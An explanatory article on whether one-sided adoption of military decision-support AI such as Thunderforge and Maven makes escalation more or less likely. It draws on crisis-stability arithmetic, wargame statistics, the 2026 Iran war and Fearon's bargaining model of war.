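# Escalation when only one side of a conflict uses military decision-support AI

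## Decision-support AI, escalation and crisis stability

Decision-support AI is software that interprets information, forecasts events or recommends actions to people who make the final decision. Armed forces use it to digest intelligence reports, draft plans and compare options. Some of these tools also simulate how possible actions would play out against a modelled opponent and compare the results. In many conflicts, one party (the "equipped side") has such a tool and its adversary (the "unequipped side") has none or a much weaker one.

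When only one side has decision-support AI, escalation could become more or less likely. A commander with a clearer view of the situation may avoid a blunder, or may see an opportunity and take it. Leaders on the other side who know they are being outpaced may back down, or may act early, before the gap does them more harm. Few experiments have varied which side has the tool, so most conclusions are inferred from related evidence: formal models of war, older wargames, tests of language models and the history of crises. Most of the ideas needed to make these inferences date from the Cold War.

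### One cycle of a simulation-based tool

Suppose a state whose headquarters has a simulation-based tool sees a neighbour's navy gathering near a disputed strait. The tool's cycle starts with satellite images, intercepted radio traffic, ship-tracking data and officers' messages, many of them late, duplicated or contradictory. A large language model (an AI system, trained on very large amounts of text, which produces text, including plans and advice) identifies which ship each report describes, where and when it was seen, and the source. The software combines these details into a picture of the situation, such as twelve warships and two fuel tankers, probably on exercise.

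Next the software generates courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. One plan would send patrol aircraft to watch the fleet, and another would send warships to escort merchant vessels through the strait. The software then simulates each plan. It can simulate its own side's moves mostly from physics and logistics, such as how far a ship can travel on its fuel, but it needs an opponent model to simulate the neighbour's moves. This model represents the neighbour's aims, beliefs and likely responses. It might be a set of rules, a statistical estimate from past behaviour, or a language model instructed to play the neighbour's admiral.

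Because chance affects the outcome, the tool runs each plan many times and turns the outcomes into a score. A simple method is to multiply the value of each outcome by how often it occurs and add the results. For example, a withdrawal by the neighbour might count +10, a stand-off 0 and an exchange of fire −100. If escorts lead to a withdrawal in 70% of runs, a stand-off in 25% and an exchange of fire in 5%, they score 7 + 0 − 5 = 2. If patrol aircraft lead to a withdrawal in 40%, a stand-off in 59% and an exchange of fire in 1%, they score 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The commander therefore sees patrol aircraft at the top of the list.

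If the opponent model has the neighbour fire on escorts in 1% of runs instead of 5%, and withdraw in the other 4%, escorts score 7.4 − 1 = 6.4 and rank first. The advice reverses even though nothing in the strait has changed, because it depends on a guess about the neighbour that nobody at headquarters can check until the ships meet.

The commander then picks a plan, rejects the list or asks for another run, and the force's actions feed back into the system as new reports. How useful this human step is depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A precise score, such as 6.4, makes the guess behind it look more certain than it is.

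### Thunderforge

A real example is Thunderforge, a US project for planning large military operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office to Silicon Valley, announced the prototype contract in March 2025, with Scale AI as the lead contractor. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reported that Scale AI supplies AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence), Anduril supplies its Lattice software platform, and Microsoft supplies its language models. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) says that Anduril provides the modelling and simulation, and promises that the system will work "always under human oversight". The first users are the headquarters responsible for US forces in the Indo-Pacific and in Europe.

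The military's request closely follows the cycle above. According to DefenseScoop, it wanted software that can take in and summarise large volumes of information, find patterns, draft operation plans and orders, and automatically wargame courses of action, comparing their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Such a comparison leaves more of the weighing to the staff than a single ranked list would. The first planned uses were campaign development, the allocation of resources across a theatre and strategic assessment. This work is slow compared with an air-defence battle, although, according to the solicitation, planners often do it under significant time pressure.

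Indo-Pacific Command chose its annual Pacific Sentry exercise for a first trial of Thunderforge. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) described the exercise as one in which headquarters staff and subordinate commands face a simulated enemy. According to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, some of the system's functions were tested in a tabletop exercise that June. The report described several agents that critique a war plan from the perspective of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have overlooked. The project was then at an early stage.

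In January 2026, Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) still listed agentic planning among "prototype programs". *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a company blog post, described Thunderforge's use of mass simulation only in the future tense, saying that agents "will be designed to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight".

The latest account, from October 2026, makes stronger claims. *Media Monitor* (2026), a short news digest, relays a Breaking Defense item according to which AI agents now speed up planning, simulation and decision-making across both commands. According to the item, agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a task that used to take specialists weeks of coding. It also reports independent testing in which planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good.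 However, the item describes a Scale AI e-book and identifies the tester only as a leading defence research organisation. The same figure appears in the title of the e-book's sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Thunderforge therefore seems to be in use at the two headquarters, but the evidence for the speed gain comes from promotional material. Mission analysis is also an early stage of planning, in which a staff works out what its task requires. Completing it faster does not show that the simulated opponent resembles a real one, or how an adversary without such tools would respond.

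Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads Indo-Pacific Command, told the US Senate in April 2026 that in a crisis his forces would see, understand, decide and act faster than any adversary. The purpose, he said, was to gain "first mover advantage while mitigating the risk of miscalculation" (Paparo, 2026, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*). Much of the disagreement about decision-support AI and escalation is over whether one tool can serve both aims.

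### Neighbouring technologies

Arguments about military AI often fail to distinguish between several technologies. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. Target-recognition software labels the objects that a camera or radar detects, such as a tank or a lorry. An early-warning sensor, such as a satellite that detects missile launches, provides information about the present. Sensors and recognition software may send reports to a planning tool, but neither simulates how a conflict with an opponent could unfold.

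Software that proposes targets to an officer for approval counts as decision support. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran. Jones, a lecturer on war and conflict at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI had vastly shortened the time from identifying a target to destroying it, and that strikes of such speed and volume would have been almost impossible otherwise. But an officer using targeting software wants to know what the force can hit and in what order, which doesn't require a model of the opponent. A planning simulation does require one, because its user wants to know what the enemy will do afterwards. The Iran campaign is therefore evidence about the speed one side can gain in striking targets, and applying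 it to the handling of a crisis requires inference.

The boundary between informing a decision and carrying it out can also blur. A Belfer Center article on AI agents in military planning suggests that once a commander has chosen a course of action, agents could rapidly publish the orders that follow from it.

### Escalation and Kahn's ladder

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition is close to the one in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Because escalation depends on how at least one side sees a change, dropping more bombs of the same kind on the same kind of target may not count, while a small technical change may. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, allied planners used cruise missiles against an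 air-defence target because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

Better intelligence might have warned NATO, but RAND's researchers point out that leaders often form their attitude to an act only when it occurs. Even US analysts cannot predict with certainty how their own government would react to, say, the deliberate destruction of its satellites. This limits every opponent model, however much data it uses, because on some questions the adversary has no settled view for it to reproduce.

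The best-known model of escalation is the ladder that the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described in *On Escalation* (1965). It divides a hypothetical confrontation between superpowers into 44 rungs in seven groups, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm" war at the top (Duck of Minerva, *The ladder of escalation*, 2006). Kahn called the first three rungs, which include diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, subcrisis manoeuvring. More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. In 1960, he had written that escalation would probably run out of control. An essay in Prospect links his change of mind to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least near the beginning.

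Kahn offered the escalation ladder as an aid to thought and warned against treating it as a rigid template, as Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) stresses. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study, still raises two objections. First, a ladder puts every step in one order, although nobody can say in general whether the first conventional bombing of a city is worse than the first gas attack on a military target. Second, climbing takes effort, whereas states can slip into a wider war without trying. Because "you cannot fall up a ladder", the study prefers to compare escalation to crossing a steep mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. The first objection applies with some force to software. A tool that scores outcomes on a single scale has to include a value for how bad the gas attack is relative to the bombing, and the commander who reads the score may never learn that it does.

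Strategists also derived the idea of escalation dominance from the ladder. A side has it when it can escalate in ways that hurt the adversary and the adversary cannot do the same in return. Vendors use a similar idea to argue for decision-support AI. Scale AI's white paper describes "deterrence by decision advantage", in which an adversary who knows that US forces see more clearly and adapt faster will be more hesitant to attack. In the historical cases that RAND's researchers examined, however, even a vastly stronger side seldom achieved dominance over a committed opponent. Attempts to impose it more often led both sides to escalate, as the weaker one looked for strengths of its own. Those cases concern firepower and conventional forces, so they do not settle what an advantage in planning would do, but they make it unsafe to assume that the side without AI will give way.

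### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Deliberate escalation is escalation that the acting side intends. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign in the First World War is a standard case. German leaders knew the step was drastic and took it hoping to cripple the British war economy. Britain fought on, and the campaign drew the United States into the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

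Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes an action that it does not intend as escalation but the other side sees as escalation. In late 1950, for example, United Nations forces drove north through Korea. Officials considered the possibility that China would intervene but dismissed it. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would enter the war, but their signals were too subtle, and they did not realise that Washington had missed them. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river on the Chinese border had triggered the intervention, but later work in Chinese records suggests that the line that mattered to Beijing was the 38th parallel, much further south. Scholars needed decades to identify this threshold even with access to the archives, so military planners were unlikely to identify it during the war.

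Accidental escalation results from an event that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or a mistaken identification. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, the source of all three cases, separates the mechanisms because they call for different remedies. Threats can deter a government from a step it is considering, but if it does not recognise the step as escalation, somebody has to explain where the threshold lies. Preventing accidents requires training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement. These remedies can conflict, since measures that deter an enemy may raise the chance of an accident.

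Real events can combine different kinds of escalation. In August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against a North Vietnamese attack that never took place. The United States responded with deliberate air strikes on naval facilities, based on that error. A decision-support tool could contribute to escalation in three ways. It could report a false contact that starts the chain of events, hide the danger of an action by misjudging the opponent's threshold for escalation, or make a drastic option look justified by giving it a favourable score. None of the historical cases involved such a tool or a one-sided advantage from having one, so the parallel is an inference about mechanisms and doesn't show how often they would occur.

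Some analysts think the fear of inadvertent war is overdone. CNAS (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have begun without policymakers' authorisation. That is a fair warning against treating every collision at sea as the start of a major war. But a war that one government authorises can still surprise the other. Mao's government authorised China's intervention in Korea after the other side had crossed a line without realising it.

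### Crisis stability

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. It depends on what each side expects from waiting, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Let P be the value that a government places on a peaceful end to the crisis, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the enemy does. Assume that peace is best and that being struck is worst, so that P > F > S. If the government thinks the enemy will strike with probability p, then waiting is worth (1 − p)P + pS. Striking first becomes the better choice once

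p > (P − F) / (P − S).

If peace is worth 0, a war after striking first −50 and a war after being struck −100, a government should wait unless it thinks an enemy attack is more likely than not. If a new capability improves the result of striking first from −50 to −20, the tipping point falls from one half to one fifth. A much weaker suspicion is then enough to start a war, even though neither government has become more aggressive. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate have the opposite effect. They make striking first almost as bad as being struck, so the tipping point approaches certainty.

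The formula also shows that beliefs can destabilize a crisis as much as capabilities can. A planning tool might change F by finding a better opening attack. Even if F and S stay the same, the tool might unsettle the crisis if leaders on the unequipped side guess that it is recommending a strike and raise their own estimate of p. Both effects could also occur if both sides had tools. When only one side has a tool, the pressures on the two governments may differ, and it is not obvious which government would feel more pressed to move first.

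Strategists have studied such pressures in nuclear forces. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes "use-or-lose" pressure on new nuclear states, whose few weapons might not survive an attack. It also recounts the political scientist Barry Posen's argument from the 1980s that, in a purely conventional war in Europe, NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defense radars and ballistic missile submarines for ordinary military reasons. Moscow might then have concluded that it was losing its warning system and its means of retaliation, and have considered using nuclear weapons while it still could. In this scenario inadvertent escalation destroys crisis stability. Escalation and crisis stability are still separate ideas, because a crisis can also escalate by stages when neither government sees an advantage in striking first. If both expect nuclear war to be ruinous, one of them may even feel safer taking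 military action just below that level.

### What a wargame can and cannot show

Researchers cannot start real crises to see how a planning tool affects them, so much of the evidence comes from wargames, which are structured simulations of conflict where human or machine players make decisions and see the consequences. In a typical game for human players, each team gets a scenario, a set of forces and some private information. The teams write down their moves, umpires or software work out the results, and play resumes from the new situation.

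Such a game lets observers hear why a team escalated, what it thought the other team was doing, and when it trusted or ignored the advice it was given. Even a single play can reveal a route to war that no planner had considered.

Wargaming is a poor way to estimate how often crises end in war. Expert players are scarce and a serious game can take days, so organisers may run it only a handful of times. If three groups play and two of the games end in war, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 9% to about 99%, which rules out almost nothing. Testing whether giving the tool to one side changes that rate requires many more games. If the tool raised the frequency of war from 30% to 50%, an experiment would need roughly 93 games with the tool on one side and 93 with no tool to have the customary 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the tool on both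 sides, or only on the other side, would add about 93 games for each arrangement.

Even a large number of wargames would not give a forecast. The designers partly determine what can happen by choosing the scenario and the permitted moves. Players know that nobody will die and that they will not face an electorate or a court afterwards. If 40% of games end in war, that is the rate for those players in that scenario, not the probability of war in the Taiwan Strait. Comparing two versions of the same game is more reliable because both have the same artificial features, but the comparison can still mislead if the AI tool affects people differently when the stakes are real.

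Researchers can run language models through the same crisis hundreds of times, so wargames with machine players don't have a shortage of runs. The resulting statistics are precise, but they describe only how those models behave under those instructions. The same limit applies to the automated wargames inside a tool like Thunderforge. In the example of the strait, ten thousand more runs would establish the share that ends in shooting to within a fraction of a percentage point, but the headquarters would learn nothing more about whether the neighbour's captains would open fire.

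## What it means for only one side to have the tool

Real opponents seldom differ as neatly as those in the example of the strait, where one headquarters had a planning tool and the fleet across the water had none. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, does describe the real world that way, saying "This is a have, have-not world" (Al-Monitor, 2026). But a government may buy good software and give it outdated intelligence, or have no software and act on the results of an ally's. Two opponents can differ in whether they have a tool, how good it is, what data it receives, how far decisions depend on it, and what each knows about the other's, and any of these differences can exist without the rest.

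### Five differences between opponents

A side has a tool if its own staff can run it during the crisis. Alliances complicate this definition because a side can also benefit from a tool that its ally runs. According to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a November 2026 analysis by a US Air Force officer, US Central Command reportedly used software resembling Palantir's Maven Smart System to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen. The opposing Houthi forces have to deal with the software's output regardless of who owns it.

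A tool's quality depends on the task. Software that is excellent at finding missile launchers in satellite images may be poor at predicting how a government will respond to losing them. Access to such tools may also spread faster than access to good ones. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith argues that AI is giving many more organisations access to analysis that once required specialists and large institutions. If he is right, both sides in future conflicts will more often have a tool, and they will differ in how good it is and how well their leaders judge its output.

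How useful or dangerous a decision-support tool is can depend on its data. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for Maven in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Iran could not match that, but it could get data from others. In May 2026 the State Department's *Fact Sheet* on Iranian procurement accused one Chinese company of giving Iran satellite imagery and another of photographing US and allied bases at Iran's request. American officials also say that Iran obtained Chinese images before its missiles hit an air base in Jordan on 17 July, killing three US soldiers. Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026), which relays their account from the Wall Street Journal, adds that Beijing rejects the allegation and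 that Iran had other sources, including its own satellites, agents and Russian intelligence. A side can evidently narrow a gap in data without narrowing the gap in software.

Dependence is the hardest of the five to observe. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, reports that Israel's Habsora system generated up to 100 targets a day in Gaza, where human analysts used to find about 50 a year. The IDF (2024), Israel's armed forces, says that Habsora only points analysts to objects worth investigating, and that such tools "cannot constitute the sole basis for identifying a target". Both descriptions could fit the same software. How much analysts depend on it shows in how long they spend on each suggestion and how often they reject one, and outsiders have no figures for either. At the other extreme, an admiral who has made up his mind before the briefing doesn't depend on his tool at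 all, so his having it makes no difference to the neighbour's fleet.

An adversary may know that the other side has AI decision support but have to guess the rest. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools were helping US leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", but DefenseScoop noted that he did not say which tools. Shafaq News' *US-Israeli AI advantage has not translated into strategic victory against Iran* (2026) summarised an analysis by Tasnim, an Iranian state-affiliated agency, which conceded that the enemy's AI had clear tactical superiority but said it could not judge whether escalation serves a given objective. A wartime outlet has reasons to belittle the enemy, so the analysis is weak evidence of what Iran's leaders believed in private.

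In the strict sense, adoption is one-sided when a tool appreciably changes what one side decides and no comparable tool does the same for the other. This requires that the side have a good enough tool, usable data and leaders who act on the output. A government may also disperse its missiles or strike early because it wrongly believes its rival has an excellent tool, even if the rival has none. A secret tool, by contrast, changes its owner's conduct but not the rival's until the rival notices something. An experiment that varies only what players know about a rival's AI therefore tests something different from one in which half of them get a tool.

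### The stronger side or the weaker side

The effect probably also depends on which side was stronger to begin with. Suppose both governments expect the stronger side to win a war 80% of the time, and a tool raises its owner's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The gap widens to 90–10 if the stronger side gets the tool and narrows to 70–30 if the weaker side does.

In the conflicts between the United States and Iran and between Israel and Hamas, the stronger side had decision-support AI. The weaker side can rarely respond in kind, and RAND's historical cases suggest that it will look for other advantages. Iran found one in its ability to threaten the world's oil traffic in the Strait of Hormuz.

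Ukraine is the best-known case of a weaker side with good tools. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Ukrainian forces used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which gave them accurate Russian troop positions for long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. This is evidence that software can help a weaker army fight. But the war was already months old, so Kherson is little evidence of whether having such tools beforehand would have made Ukraine more or less likely to end up at war. Good tools might deter a stronger neighbour, but they might also embolden the weaker side to refuse a settlement or lead the neighbour to attack before the tools improve. A weaker side may also use its tool mainly to watch for signs of its own defeat, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s with VRYAN, a computer model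 that compared Soviet strength with American.

### The comparison with neither and both

If crises end in shooting more often when only one side has a tool, the imbalance may be to blame. Or the tool may make its user more aggressive, in which case shooting would be even more likely if both sides had one. To tell these explanations apart, we need to compare the same crisis between two states, A and B, when neither has the tool, only A has it, only B has it, and both have it. The table gives invented escalation rates for three possible worlds.

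| What drives escalation | Neither has the tool | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool adds risk by itself | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| The imbalance adds risk | 20% | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| A's tool adds risk, B's reduces it | 20% | 35% | 10% | 25% |

An observer who saw only the first two columns of figures would find a rise in every row, and might blame the imbalance each time. A simple sum corrects the mistake. Average the two lopsided cases and subtract the average of the two even ones:

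effect of imbalance = (only A + only B) / 2 − (neither + both) / 2

The imbalance itself adds 0 points of risk when each tool adds risk on its own, 15 points when the risk comes from only one side having a tool, and 0 points when the two tools have opposite effects. In the third case, a crisis is most dangerous when only A has the tool, but the imbalance still contributes nothing because A's tool adds 15 points and B's removes 10 regardless of what the other side has. A government deciding whether to share software with a rival would want to know which case applies, because sharing doubles the added risk in the first case and eliminates it in the second.

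An effect is therefore due to one-sidedness only if it changes when the other side also gets the tool and when neither side has it. Both sides count as having the tool only if they are roughly equal in all five respects. Two states with the same software are still unequal if one has satellites and the other relies on newspapers. For a given crisis, we almost never have historical evidence for more than one column of the table.

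### Systems in service in 2026

The best documented system is the American Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to have software search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. According to CSIS, it now combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, with possible targets marked. The user selects a target and sees which aircraft or other weapons could strike it, ranked by criteria such as time, distance and fuel, and can then order the strike from the same screen. Language models let staff question the data in ordinary English. A former technology chief on the project has said that the models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. This is the closest thing to an opponent model in the public descriptions of Maven.

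*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said that the number of Maven users grew from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison concerns how fast a staff can process targets. Thunderforge is much closer than Maven to simulation-based decision support.

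NATO has its own version of Maven, which reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. NATO's military headquarters announced this on 30 June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Some accounts give August, probably because the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) is dated 12 August. The milestone means that the system meets the requirements of NATO's operational command, and a security board separately cleared it for classified networks. Installation across subordinate headquarters was still under way, so the announcement is good evidence that NATO has the system but poor evidence that NATO depends on it. The exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 is relevant to escalation because the system automated the responses of the opposing forces. NATO was using it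 to simulate an enemy in training, however, not to predict what a real enemy would do.

Israel has used Habsora in operations since 2021, along with Lavender, a database that cross-references intelligence on suspected members of armed groups. Its military use of AI had expanded by the 2026 war with Iran. A senior military official told Ynet that command systems from the General Staff down now use AI, which helps the air force plan and coordinate strikes, and that some undisclosed systems already used AI agents.

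Public information can't settle whether only one side would have decision-support AI in a conflict between the United States and China, and each government may be guessing about the other. The Belfer Center reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations without human help. It adds that "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, has been an official aim of Chinese military modernisation since 2020. These reports don't show which AI tools, if any, a Chinese headquarters would have during a crisis over Taiwan.

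### The war with Iran

The best-documented conflict with a large gap in AI decision support is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran did have some AI. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, by the security company Recorded Future, judges that Iranian hackers probably used generative AI to write malware, translate and deceive victims, but that it did not fundamentally improve their capabilities. None of these uses amounts to a command system like Maven, so Iran counts as the side without the tool.

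American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. Within 38 days they had struck more than 13,000. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merged radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions. After a strike it could review the damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes. Software also helped protect the attackers. The head of US Air Force special operations said that AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

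Staffs used the system heavily. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) reported that peak daily use rose by 4,425%, to around 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. These figures don't show what the use achieved, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples when asked. Bombing also slowed after the opening day, to between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to a CSIS count that Al-Monitor cites. By then the limit was probably something other than the software's speed, perhaps the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets.

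The public record contains very little about simulation. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "simulating battle scenarios", as well as for intelligence assessments and finding targets. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, places that work in the lead-up to the first strikes. Neither source describes the scenarios. Central Command may have used them to test routes past Iranian radars, or to predict what Tehran would do if its supreme leader were killed, as he was in the opening attack. Only the second use would be of much interest to the study of escalation.

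*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that it is also unclear how closely people supervised the tools. This matters most for the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps still did not show the school, which stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. The site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials nevertheless told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. The accounts are compatible, since a person failed to update a map, the software used the map, and nobody caught the result in time. The equipped side's enormous advantage in software did not correct a fault in its own data.

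Cooper says that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days, but the April ceasefire gave way to renewed fighting in July. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, continuing strikes and a US naval blockade in late November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who thinks that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, which O'Connor compares to complaints by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan. If commanders ran short of useful targets long before Maven existed, AI can't simply be blamed for the disappointing result.

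The early successes also cannot simply be credited to the AI, because the attackers had many other advantages. ProPublica found that in Israel's shorter attack on Iran in June 2025, commandos whom Israeli intelligence had recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries destroyed air defences in the first hours, and a fake message lured senior commanders to a bunker, which Israeli jets then bombed. Euronews (2025) reported that Iranian officials had apparently assumed Israel would not attack while nuclear talks were under way. The commandos, the deception and Iran's complacency would have helped an attacker that had no AI. GRIP's researchers likewise could not tell whether the destruction in Gaza would have been as great without AI: "in the absence of an alternative reality, it is impossible to say".

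The war provides a figure for only one case in the table, a crisis in which only the stronger side had the tool. If neither side had had it, the United States might still have attacked but hit fewer targets on the first day. If Iran had had a comparable tool, it might have hidden its launchers better or fired them sooner. Iran's missile strike on the base in Jordan in July was a serious escalation by the side without the tool, but the officials who described it stressed the role of foreign imagery, so the strike is better evidence about data than about software.

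The largest escalation was the decision to start the war, and there is almost no public evidence about what role the software played in it. In January, just over a month before the first strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. It is not publicly known whether anyone in Washington chose war because they expected the software to make it short. If anyone did, the tool had affected the crisis before it selected any targets, by changing how much its owners expected to lose in a war.

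## Whether better information on one side makes war less likely

A clear forecast of the losses a war would bring might help prevent it. Political scientists have long argued that governments fight partly because they misjudge each other. If so, a tool that corrects one side's misjudgements should prevent some wars. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave this argument its standard form, but it discusses governments in general, so applying it to software that only one side has is an inference.

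### Why governments miss bargains

War is wasteful because two states that end a war with a new border could have agreed on the same border beforehand and kept the soldiers and money they lost. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and the losses from fighting would be a for A and b for B. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. In Fearon's example, two players can agree on a split of $100 or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off.

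This reasoning assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that leaders do not seek risk for its own sake, and that whatever is in dispute can be divided. The last assumption looks doubtful for a throne or a holy city, but governments can often add money or other issues to a deal. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

Governments sometimes fail to reach a bargain acceptable to both, partly because each knows things the other does not. If both players in the $100 game felt sure of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of the money could satisfy both. Even governments that agree about the military odds may not know how much suffering the other would accept over the issue.

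Rival governments could ask each other whether they would fight, but they have no reason to trust the answers. Each does best to give whatever answer leads the other to demand least, so the answer carries no information. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign minister predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the warning had little effect. A government can make itself more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but that itself creates a risk of war.

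Decision-support AI might help here. If one side can use satellite images, intercepted messages and past behaviour to work out what its rival would accept, it does not need to ask, and the rival's reasons for lying matter less. The tool would not help with the other main cause of war in Fearon's account, which is that a government may be unable to commit itself to keeping a deal. Preventive wars against a rising rival are an example.

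Better information on one side also does not correct the other side's illusions. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's intelligence service had given its army a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in north-east Asia. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and they refused Japan's repeated offers of compromise. Japan could not correct this belief, because the Russians had no reason to trust its claims and because revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it. Japan, the better-informed side, attacked first, though its information came from human spies rather than AI.

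### A bargaining example

A small calculation shows what a tool could achieve and how it could fail. Suppose the equipped side would win a war with probability 0.5 at a cost of 0.1, so war is worth 0.4 to it. It makes a single demand, and the rival either accepts or goes to war. The rival knows its own cost of war, but the equipped side knows only that this cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4. Fearon solves the general form of this game in an appendix.

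A rival with cost b gets 0.5 − b from war and 1 − x from accepting a demand of x. It therefore refuses if b is less than x − 0.5, which happens with probability (x − 0.5)/0.4. Without the tool, the equipped side can expect

0.4 × (x − 0.5)/0.4 + x × [1 − (x − 0.5)/0.4].

The government's average payoff is highest at a demand of x = 0.65, where the chance of war is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%. A demand of 0.5 would rule out war but yield only 0.5, compared with an average of 0.556 for the higher demand, so a perfectly rational government would accept the 37.5% risk.

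Suppose a tool correctly places the rival's cost of fighting in one of four equal bands. The best demand is then the largest one that every rival in that band would accept.

| Rival's cost of war | What war is worth to the rival | Demand if the tool is right | Demand if the tool errs one band upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
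| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.8 | no higher band |

War no longer occurs, and the equipped side's average result rises from 0.556 to 0.65. The rival's average result falls from 0.378 to 0.35, so the equipped side gains more than avoiding war saves the two sides together. Rivals that would suffer small losses in a war do better than before, because they now receive a demand they can accept. Rivals that would suffer the largest losses are hurt most by the change. A rival whose war losses would be 0.35 used to give up 0.65 of the prize and now gives up 0.8.

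Every rival would therefore want the tool to place it in the lowest band. It can move troops, stage exercises or plant messages to look readier for war than it is. The tool's data then can't be trusted any more than the rival's own answers can.

In this game, an error by the tool can cause war only if it overestimates the rival's cost of fighting. A rival with a cost of 0.18 would have accepted the original demand of 0.65, because the remaining 0.35 is better than the 0.32 it expects from war. If the tool places that cost one band too high, the equipped side demands 0.70, which leaves the rival only 0.30, so it fights. If the tool had placed the cost one band too low, the equipped side would have demanded 0.5 and lost a tenth of the prize, but there would have been no war.

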